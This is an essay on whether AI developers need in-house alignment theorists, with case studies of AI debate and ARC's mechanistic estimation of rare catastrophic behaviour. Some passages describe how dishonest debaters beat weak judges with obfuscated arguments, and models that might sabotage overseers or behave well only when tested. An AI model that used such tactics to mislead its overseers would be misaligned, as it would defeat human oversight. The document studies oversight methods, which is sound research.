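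They reasoned that a company that does research for its own inventions should do more when its inventors use the results, and less when rivals use them. A company that does research mainly to build a reputation with customers or regulators should not mind others using its work, and might even welcome it. They matched the patents and scientific papers of 4,736 American companies from 1980 to 2006, and treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventor had used it.

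Companies whose patents cited their own papers went on to publish more, by about half a paper per year for each extra citation. Companies published less when close competitors' patents cited their work, and about four outside citations offset one from the company itself. Citations to recent, high-quality papers were the ones that mattered, particularly when the patents were in the company's main area of technology. Arora and colleagues concluded that these patterns are inconsistent with the view that companies invest in research "principally to absorb external knowledge".

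Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, found the same pattern in 3,807 manufacturers up to 2015, though they did not claim that it was causal. A company's stock of papers also added more to its market value when its own patents used them, and less when rivals' patents did. Rivals' use had grown faster than companies' use of their own papers, and Arora and his colleagues suggested that this might help explain why companies cut research. Their example was Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, whose discoveries often benefited other companies, such as Apple and Microsoft. Xerox did earn back its investment through inventions close to its main business, such as the laser printer.

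This evidence counts against the claim that absorptive capacity is enough to keep a laboratory open, but it counts less against the claim that scientists help a company absorb outside work. A company might fund research for its own products and become better at reading other people's papers as a side effect. The main regression in the 2017 paper cannot rule this out because it does not include how much outside science a company used.

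Outside knowledge may also enter a company through its own papers. Suppose a company chemist reads a university result, extends it to a compound the company cares about and publishes the extension, and the company's engineers then cite her paper in a patent. The citation counts as use of the company's own research, although she could not have written the paper without the university's work.

The companies also cited few of their own papers in their patents. About 17% of the papers were cited in at least one patent, and only about a fifth of those, or fewer than 4% of all the papers, were cited in a patent from the same company. Engineers surely use some research they never cite, but it would be odd for companies to pay for all this work if their own inventions were the only benefit.

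Leten and colleagues found that outside papers contributed much more to innovation than the companies' own, but patents also cite outside papers far more often. Based on the average number of each, one more citation to a company's own paper was associated with roughly nine times as much additional innovation as one more citation to an outside paper. This estimate is rough because a few companies account for many of the citations. If it is about right, drug companies got most of their science from outside, but managers also had good reason to favour research that fed directly into their own products.

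### Can companies buy outside science instead?

A company that wants a university's discovery can license the patent, buy the start-up that owns it or hire the graduate student who did the experiments. If these methods work well enough, the company has little need for scientists who keep up with the literature.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, tested how companies respond to each kind of university output: papers, patents and people with PhDs. Simply comparing university output with corporate R&D would mislead, because a promising new technology attracts both universities and companies. So they used changes in federal research budgets predicted from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. These changes have little to do with how promising the science is, and they affect a company more if its field depends on grants from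 the agency whose budget changed.

The table shows how companies' own activity changed when each kind of relevant university output rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The last column counts employees listed in a directory of accomplished scientists.

| University output | Company patents | Company papers | Company scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | little effect | little effect | little effect |
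| PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

So companies do less in-house research when universities produce finished inventions, and more when universities produce trained people. Papers alone have neither effect, at least on average. University patents also reduced companies' profits. Arora and colleagues take this to mean that companies lose more from competing with university inventions, perhaps through start-ups, than they gain from being able to buy them.

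The result for papers is the hardest to reconcile with Cohen and Levinthal's model. If a company's own research helps it use outside papers, an increase in the number of relevant papers should make that research more worthwhile. Arora and colleagues think established companies have only a limited ability to absorb abstract ideas.

That could result from low absorptive capacity. About a third of the 3,372 companies in the sample published no papers, and a company without scientists is unlikely to hire some because universities have published more. The average may therefore hide companies that do respond. A later version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, found a stronger correlation between university papers and corporate innovation in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier.

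Timing may matter as well. Cockburn and Henderson found that most of the 21 important drugs they tabulated reached the market more than ten years after the key discovery. Arora and colleagues counted older papers but reduced their weight by 15% a year, to about a fifth after ten years, so they could have missed some slow effects. They also cite work by Azoulay and others, who found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents. More than half of the patents that resulted from NIH grants were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so companies evidently used knowledge that nobody had intended for them.

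Some of this substitution seems unlikely for alignment theory. Nobody can patent a theorem as such, and nonprofits that work on alignment theory rarely sell anything that competes with a developer's models. A developer could still pay an outside group to turn its theory into a working test, and then decide it no longer needs its own theorists. This could be a sensible way to save money as long as the test's assumptions still hold for each new model.

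A buyer also needs to know what is worth buying. In the late nineteenth century, American railroads, steelmakers and telegraph companies relied largely on outside inventions and set up laboratories to check the quality of what they bought, such as steel for rails. In the early twentieth century, AT&T, General Electric and DuPont used research partly to evaluate and adapt inventions they had acquired. An AI developer could employ a few theorists to evaluate and adapt outside alignment research, even if it never wanted them to prove anything new.

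The effect of PhD graduates is more encouraging for those who want developers to employ theorists. It suggests that university science reaches companies largely through the people they hire, and Arora and colleagues found that companies near the frontier benefited most. If AI developers behave similarly, outside funders may do more to change who works at developers by paying to train alignment theorists than by paying only for papers. But a graduate who joins a developer may stop doing theory, and the patents and papers in this study would not show whether she still reads it.

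### What carries over to AI developers

The drug studies are the best evidence in this literature that a company's own scientists help it use outside science. The association holds when economists follow the same company over time, and the broader studies find that university and corporate research complement each other most in the life sciences. The drug studies do not prove causation, because nobody assigned scientists to companies at random. The case for doing basic research in order to absorb outside research looks considerably weaker in other industries.

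Alignment theory resembles drug biology in that much of it comes from outside the companies that would use it, and understanding it often takes training in an academic discipline. Frontier AI companies have also been an exception to the general retreat from research. Arora and colleagues report that companies' share of papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. But most machine-learning research helps companies build better products, so this rise does not show that they would make the same effort for alignment theory.

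Drug companies and AI developers differ most in what they gain from understanding new research. A drug company that understands a new enzyme before its competitors can patent a compound that blocks it and sell the drug without competition for years. A developer that understands a new proof about supervising AI systems may make its model somewhat safer, which its customers may not notice.

A developer might therefore decline to hire scientists even if they would help it absorb outside theory as well as they help a drug company. The 2017 results of Arora and colleagues make this seem quite likely. Companies budgeted more for research when recent work had fed into their main technology, and a theorist studying problems that will only arise in later systems would have little such work to show. Some alignment theory could pay for itself sooner, for instance if it led to a cheaper way of checking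 a model's answers during training. Developers are more likely to hire for that kind of theory without outside encouragement.

Companies published less when rivals used their work, but an AI developer would probably lose few customers if rivals used its alignment theory. The developer therefore has one less reason to cut theorists, though this does not give it a reason to hire them.

AI developers would also have a harder time than drug companies telling whether absorption is working. Drug companies can count patents, and clinical trials eventually show whether a compound helps patients. A developer could record which changes to its training or safety tests came from outside theory, but it might not learn whether those changes helped until it had built much more capable systems. Papers coauthored with outside groups are easier to count, but this measure has the same weakness as in Cockburn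 and Henderson's study, because developers that write such papers probably differ from the others in many ways.

A developer that hires theorists should probably have them work closely with the people who train its models. Arora and colleagues measured the share of a company's patents that named an inventor who had also recently published a paper for the company, which was about a fifth. When this share rose by one standard deviation, the company became about 30% more likely to cite its own research in a patent. Other companies were no more likely to cite that research, so it does not seem that these companies were simply writing papers that everybody found more useful.

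## AI debate, a theory that moved between employers with its authors

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that people cannot easily judge. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner. Debate is one kind of scalable oversight, the field's term for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

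Debate has a body of theorems, and its authors have since worked for three developers, two governments and several nonprofits. If developers can use such theory only with help from people who produce it, we would expect debate to have become established where its authors worked and to have declined where they left.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote it while all three worked at OpenAI. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both systems do best by telling the truth, and the judge can get reliable answers to questions she could not answer alone.

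One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, one system, Alice, claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count in two, so she claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The other system, Bob, points out that the second figure is wrong. Alice splits that range as well, giving one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again points to the second figure. After two more rounds she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

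The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Counting the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds instead of four, but the judge would still check only one number at the end. If Alice gives the right total at the start, Bob has no false figure to point to.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems take to solve, to work out how far this could go. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve, the class P. If one AI system proposes answers and H checks them, the pair can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Adding an opponent goes further. Alice wins on question q if she can make a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives, or in symbols:

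∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each extra statement adds another symbol to the front of this formula and lets debate answer harder questions. If debates can get longer as questions do, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stressed that this was an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

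Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier shown six pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half of the range Alice miscounted. But a real system might know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it.

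### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes into OpenAI. She tested debate there by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. She had previously been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, and she was still a researcher at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her in April 2021.

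The researchers repeatedly changed the debate rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. For example, a liar could make an ambiguous claim early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers addressed this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the claim, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. This would work for AI systems but not for people, who can't be copied.

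*Debate update* (2020) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments and had no solution for. In an obfuscated argument, one or a few steps are wrong, but there are so many steps that neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The liar replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake could point to it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it is not prime. The liar takes the range that would have to contain the number's smallest prime factor, splits it at some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The liar can likewise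 claim that the honest debater's proof contains an error somewhere.

They admitted that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard. Their physics debates worried them more, because there they could write obfuscated arguments that they saw no way to tell apart from honest ones. To build such an argument, the liar chooses a plausible claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then defends the claim the same way. After enough repetitions, he has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

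Checking a few steps at random does not help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten will find the error 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own resources. This excludes a lot of useful knowledge. For example, an experienced engineer can be rightly confident that a bridge design is unsafe but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

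Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. Their own contribution was to show that people could easily construct such arguments in ordinary language. Yet Irving told 80,000 Hours that he did not fully understand the problem until "a couple of years ago", which would be around 2024. If the theory's lead author took about four years to fully understand an objection that his former colleagues had published, it may be hard even for a specialist to learn. However, this is one person's recollection, and a developer might not need to understand the problem as fully as Irving wanted to.

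### The theory at DeepMind and in government

Irving moved to DeepMind, where he worked on an early chatbot called Sparrow in about 2022. The next major theoretical paper was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras. They wanted the honest system to need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements to stay the same however much computation that is. If a model drafted a contract, for example, a human rater might read the same few sentences whether the contract had five pages or five hundred.

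They proved that debate can achieve this in several settings, including one in which human judgements are partly random. They also wrote the main theorem for that setting in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and put the code in a Google DeepMind repository. Their result means the honest debater no longer has to be impossibly powerful. But it seems to help little when a system knows an answer from experience and could not work it out step by step, the situation that worried Barnes and Christiano.

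DeepMind also ran experiments, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Strong language models debated before weaker models acting as judges, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

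Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, since nobody contradicts a persuasive model that is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which human judges often went wrong because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. Kenton and his colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate was better when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

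By 2025 Irving was at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, where he became chief scientist. He, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras returned to the problem from 2020 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which UK AISI lists among its research. Under their rules, Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they argue about that one.

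In the factoring example, Bob could say that each of the two claims made by Alice, the liar, has a 50% chance of being true. She could show that he is wrong only if she knew where the factor was, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw so well that she cannot find it either. The guarantee holds only under stability assumptions, which roughly require the honest side to have an argument whose conclusion does not change when the estimates are slightly off. Nobody knows how often real arguments are like this. Irving told 80,000 Hours a year later that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

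In 2025, UK AISI researchers and co-authors also published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one is a step towards using debate in practice, because a developer can then see which claims it would have to establish before relying on the method.

### New results in 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that debate may need even less of the judge's time. It counts how many parts of the transcript the judge has to look at. For any problem that debate can settle, this number needs to grow only as the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of parts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols that use one AI system instead of two and aim for the same double efficiency as the 2023 paper.

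*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The rise was barely statistically significant at the 5% level (p = .044), and the fall was not significant (p = .068). A developer could not assume from these figures that adding a debate would improve its training signal.

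*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to what a developer would want to know, because it tests whether debate gives a weak judge better labels for training a stronger model. It found that debate does. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

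Irving thinks current experiments miss the important case. He told 80,000 Hours that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can go back and forth for hours. A short debate leaves little room for a long obfuscated argument, so good results from short debates do not show that the method will work on systems that can sustain long debates.

### What happened at each developer

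The original proposal's three authors all left OpenAI. Christiano led alignment there and left in 2021, according to Syzov (2026), a reporter for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and also served as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic. Barnes also left and founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do.

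Some related work continued at OpenAI, where William Saunders and colleagues trained models in 2022 to write critiques of answers, a task that resembles one side of a debate. They found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Saunders had built the web interface for Barnes and Christiano's experiments, so he too carried the idea forward, but by staying at OpenAI rather than moving. OpenAI may have done more work on debate without publishing it.

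Amodei, who co-wrote the debate proposal, has led Anthropic from the start. He is also among the dozens of co-authors on *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which tested something much simpler than debate. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions did substantially better than either they or the assistant had done alone. Bowman and colleagues called this method a trivial baseline, and it requires no complexity theory.

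Amodei may have thought debate was less necessary than Irving did. Irving recalled that the two of them sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable, while Irving expected something to change once models surpassed people. We have only his side of this, but it suggests that a developer can understand a theory well and still decide to prioritise other work. More in-house theorists would not change that decision unless they changed the leaders' minds about the problem.

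DeepMind is the most informative case because debate work there did not depend on Irving alone. The 2024 experiments had eleven authors, all at DeepMind. Irving was not one of them, but Brown-Cohen, who had helped write the 2023 theory, was. The team also used the consultancy baseline that Julian Michael and colleagues had introduced the year before. Michael was not a co-author, so the DeepMind team could evidently adopt an experimental design without employing the person who invented it.

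It is unclear whether any developer has trained a released model with debate. Irving said that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all plan to use "some version of scalable oversight", a term that covers many methods. He also believes that developers have for some time trained models against other models' judgements of their work, but said he does not know for certain because he was no longer at a developer. Having one model grade another is different from having two models argue opposite sides, and neither remark shows that anyone has used debate this way.

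Irving has since left government and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit with a large programme of alignment theory. Its founders wrote in 2026 that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train their most capable models, though they had an interest in saying so because they were explaining why a new organisation was needed. They also considered joining a developer for better access to models, but expected that urgent work on current systems would draw them away from theory. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, so Irving now has less need of a developer's money.

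### Did developers need the authors?

One reading of this history is that developers needed theorists on staff to do much with debate. Debate began at OpenAI while its authors worked there, and the experiments that exposed its main weakness came from someone Irving had hired. DeepMind then published both theory and experiments while it employed Irving or Brown-Cohen. If DeepMind's experimentalists had needed help to see why debate was worth testing, Brown-Cohen could have explained it to them, which would have made him the gatekeeper in Cohen and Levinthal's sense.

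But a simpler explanation is that a small group wrote most of the theory, so most of it came from wherever they worked. Irving kept writing papers about debate after he moved to DeepMind, and they were published under DeepMind's name. After he moved to the UK government, the next one was published under the government's name. This would have happened even if every developer could have learned debate from the published papers alone.

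The DeepMind experiments are better evidence than the authors' moves, since ten people who had not written the 2023 paper chose to work on debate. Even they may not have needed a theorist, because anyone who trains models can understand the basic method, in which two models argue and a third decides, and running it takes no knowledge of PSPACE.

The theorems and the objections are harder to absorb than the method, and they matter most for deciding whether to rely on it. A team of experimentalists could read the 2018 paper, build a short debate, see the judge's accuracy rise and put the method into training. If their models could not yet produce long arguments, they would see no sign of obfuscated arguments in their results. Someone who knew Barnes and Christiano's work would know to test for this. She would have to follow the argument well enough to recognise the problem in a new setting,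 but she would not have to be an author of the theory and might not have to prove anything herself.

Christiano could now play part of this role at OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the company's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, which, according to Syzov, makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise but did not mention debate. He can probably judge a safety argument based on debate as well as anyone. But a board member does not work alongside the people who train models, so he is better placed to notice that a theory is being misused than to help a team apply it.

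Prover-estimator debate offers a cleaner test than the earlier work, because its authors no longer all work for developers and its rules are harder to understand than those of ordinary debate. If the first developer to use it in training had never employed any of them, reading the paper would have been enough. If DeepMind used it first, Brown-Cohen's role would be worth tracing in detail, including whether his colleagues had tried to use the paper before he explained it.

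## The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, is working on a theory for predicting how a neural network will behave from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the network. The method does not yet work on trained models like those that developers release. A developer's experimentalists therefore have little to test, whereas they can try debate without following the theorems behind it. Someone at the developer would have to follow ARC's mathematics to judge whether the method is likely to work later.

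The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it many times and count. This works badly for rare events. If a model would sabotage its overseers in one conversation in a billion, a million test conversations will almost certainly miss it. A capable model might also recognise the tests and behave well in all of them.

Knowing how a model works could make the probability of a rare catastrophe easier to estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a toy example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply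 the results, for a total of about three million runs.

### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its methods mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Mike Winer, a researcher there, illustrates this rule with a problem from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

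The Liouville function, λ, is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number. For example, 10 is 2 × 5, so λ(10) = +1, and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion.

A sampler picks m of these numbers at random, works out λ for each and takes the average:

(1/m) × (sum of λ over the m numbers)

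A mechanistic estimator starts from two assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number tells you nothing about its value at another. Its first estimate is therefore zero. Each number it checks then changes the estimate only by that number's own share of the total:

(1/2³⁰) × (sum of λ over the m numbers)

Suppose each method checks 1,000 numbers and finds that λ is +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. The sum is 40, so the sampler's estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like coin flips, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, while the sampler's estimate is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more.

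The accuracy of the mechanistic estimate depends on its assumptions. Mathematicians can prove the first one. Winer wrote in June 2026 that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ grows about as slowly as a sum of coin flips would, which is what matters for this average, though it does not imply full independence.

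A mechanistic estimator can do much worse than a sampler if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every input, but the estimator's initial guess is zero. A sampler that checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time correctly estimates the average as 1. The mechanistic estimator's answer stays very close to zero, because it has no basis for extending those results to other inputs. It needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

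ARC calls such an explanation "advice." It is meant for an algorithm rather than for people, and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Most other research on understanding neural networks tries to produce explanations that people can read.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time, provided it gets good advice.

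Call the network M, the estimator G and the error tolerance ε. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of M's output. G may take about as long as those runs would, and it must satisfy

(G − average output of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M's output

The advice can be at most about as long as the list of the network's weights. Advice of that length could still contain the answer, so ARC gives M a second input, called the context, and requires G to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. The advice then has to help with many questions about the network at once.

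The advice is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm follows the training process and builds up the advice as the network develops. This algorithm may need about as much compute as the training, which would double the developer's bill. ARC considers that a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe, but a developer may disagree if its competitors don't spend the extra money.

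ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising pattern should have a cause. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time, and the gap is too large to be chance. Something about the circuit's structure must be responsible, and the advice can describe it.

### Results on random networks

The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied these networks with random weights, as they are before training, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

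Their method starts with a statistical summary of all possible inputs and works out how each layer changes that summary, without ever running the network on an input. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computing.

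For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof applies only when the number of layers is fixed, the network is wide enough and ε is small enough.

In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better when they had four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event.

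These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method is often slower than sampling, because ARC has not optimised its code.

A random network has no learned structure for an estimator to miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result for these networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. The inductive step would be a way to update that advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

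In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. But Winer wrote in June 2026 that, on the general problem of finding structure and turning it into advice, ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He added that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

### What a developer would have to do itself

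Winer describes the process ARC hopes will eventually align a powerful model. He does not divide the work between ARC and developers, but several steps need things only a developer has. The table's middle column is an inference from what each step requires.

| Step | Who could do it | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Design estimators that match sampling | Outside theorists | Works for wide random networks with few layers |
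| Detect structure as training creates it, and turn it into advice | The developer, during training | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| Describe the inputs the model will meet in use | The developer, from its users' data | Very little concrete work |
| Define which behaviour is good or catastrophic | Either | Little recent work |
| Estimate the chance of catastrophe and train the model to reduce it | The developer | A demonstration on tiny random networks |

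The demonstration in the last row trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, using mechanistic estimates instead of samples. This method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The second step ties the theory most closely to the developer. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code, in a reasonable time, beyond what the program does when it runs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished model would reveal nothing useful. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

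If ARC is right about this, a developer would have to build the explaining algorithm into its own training system or give outsiders access to that system. Sending a finished model to an outside group for analysis would not be enough. In ARC's formal statement, the explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm. A developer that could repeat a training run exactly might therefore be able to produce the advice later, but it would have to redo much of the computation. Ordinary training may never produce structure that is so hard to find, in which case the finished weights might be enough.

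Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about relying on newly hired experts and consultants apply here. Developers often change their training methods, and after each change someone would have to work out whether the explaining algorithm still captured what mattered. That person would need to understand both ARC's theory and the developer's secret training system.

### How hard ARC's theory is to learn

Some of ARC's problems are fairly easy to share with outside researchers. Winer thinks academics could each take a kind of computation they already know well, such as transformers (the networks behind today's language models), and design an estimator for random examples of it. A mathematician can do this without knowing much about alignment.

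Other problems are harder to give to outside academics. Winer writes that the work on real-world inputs currently needs too much background, though he thinks ARC could separate out some manageable pieces. He also says deciding what to align a model to requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of the wider alignment problem, and that few people have both. He hopes to learn enough to work on it himself.

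This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that people absorb new knowledge by connecting it to what they already know. It also suggests that a gatekeeper for ARC's work would be hard to find. A developer could hire a good probability theorist who understood the estimators but could not tell which safety problems they would solve. Its existing alignment researchers would know the safety problems but struggle to understand the estimators.

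Even people at ARC have struggled to explain its research. One theorist, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, volunteered to write public explanations but kept putting it off because he could not describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two colleagues who understood them best. He wrote the explanations after leaving, partly because he expected his understanding to get worse as his memory faded and ARC's plans changed.

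β, the difficulty of learning, must have been very high if he was still unsure that he understood the theory after fifteen months of full-time work with the people who devised it. But the difficulty was probably due in part to vague plans, which a developer could not fix by hiring more theorists. ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of matching or beating sampling. Anyone who can measure the error of two estimates can check whether ARC has met this goal in a given case, so β may now be lower.

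### A contest to improve the estimators

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to work on part of ARC's problem by improving its methods for random networks. Contestants write a program that takes a network's weights and predicts the average output of each unit in the final layer, within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, provides a starter kit and scores entries automatically. Contestants can use sampling, and ARC encourages them to use AI.

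This makes the theory much easier to pick up, because a contestant doesn't need to know anything about alignment and can quickly find out whether an idea works. It also lets ARC learn from people it has never met.

In the first phase, with networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed in October with $100,000 in prizes, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

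Contestants learned a good deal about ARC's approach. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes five write-ups that found the same problem with it. Small errors in the estimated averages persist from layer to layer and add up over the network's 32 layers. One contestant found that a simple version of the approach had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Others combined the approach with sampling, and one team used a mechanistic calculation partway through the network to make its sampling estimate about 2.4 times better on networks it had not used for tuning.

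The survey appeared less than three months after the contest opened, so people can learn the part of ARC's theory about random networks fairly quickly when they have code, a clear score and help from AI. However, the published entries are probably not typical, and the teams with the best scores published nothing.

A high score also doesn't require much understanding. One contestant wrote that AI tools had done most of the work and that being able to picture the concepts would have helped. ARC offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by AI. Someone at ARC still has to read the entries and work out what they show about the larger problem. A developer would need someone with similar knowledge to do the same.

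### Whether the structure is there to find

The theorist who left ARC in 2025 had become very sceptical of its plans. One of his main worries was that some of a network's behaviour can't be explained from the network alone. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, but examining its weights can reveal only that the two words go together, so an estimator has to take such facts as given.

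But an estimator can't take every regularity as given. "The model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity, and an estimator that accepted it without explanation would miss a model that behaved well only to avoid detection. He did not see how ARC would decide which regularities need explaining.

He also feared that the search for explanations could go too far. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. An algorithm searching for the deepest explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that computes plans to deceive people.

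Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. It now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as how much less often a chess-playing network wins after losing its queen. It would take facts as given only when they describe data from outside that setting, and would prefer simpler ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learning method would treat it as a basic fact about the data.

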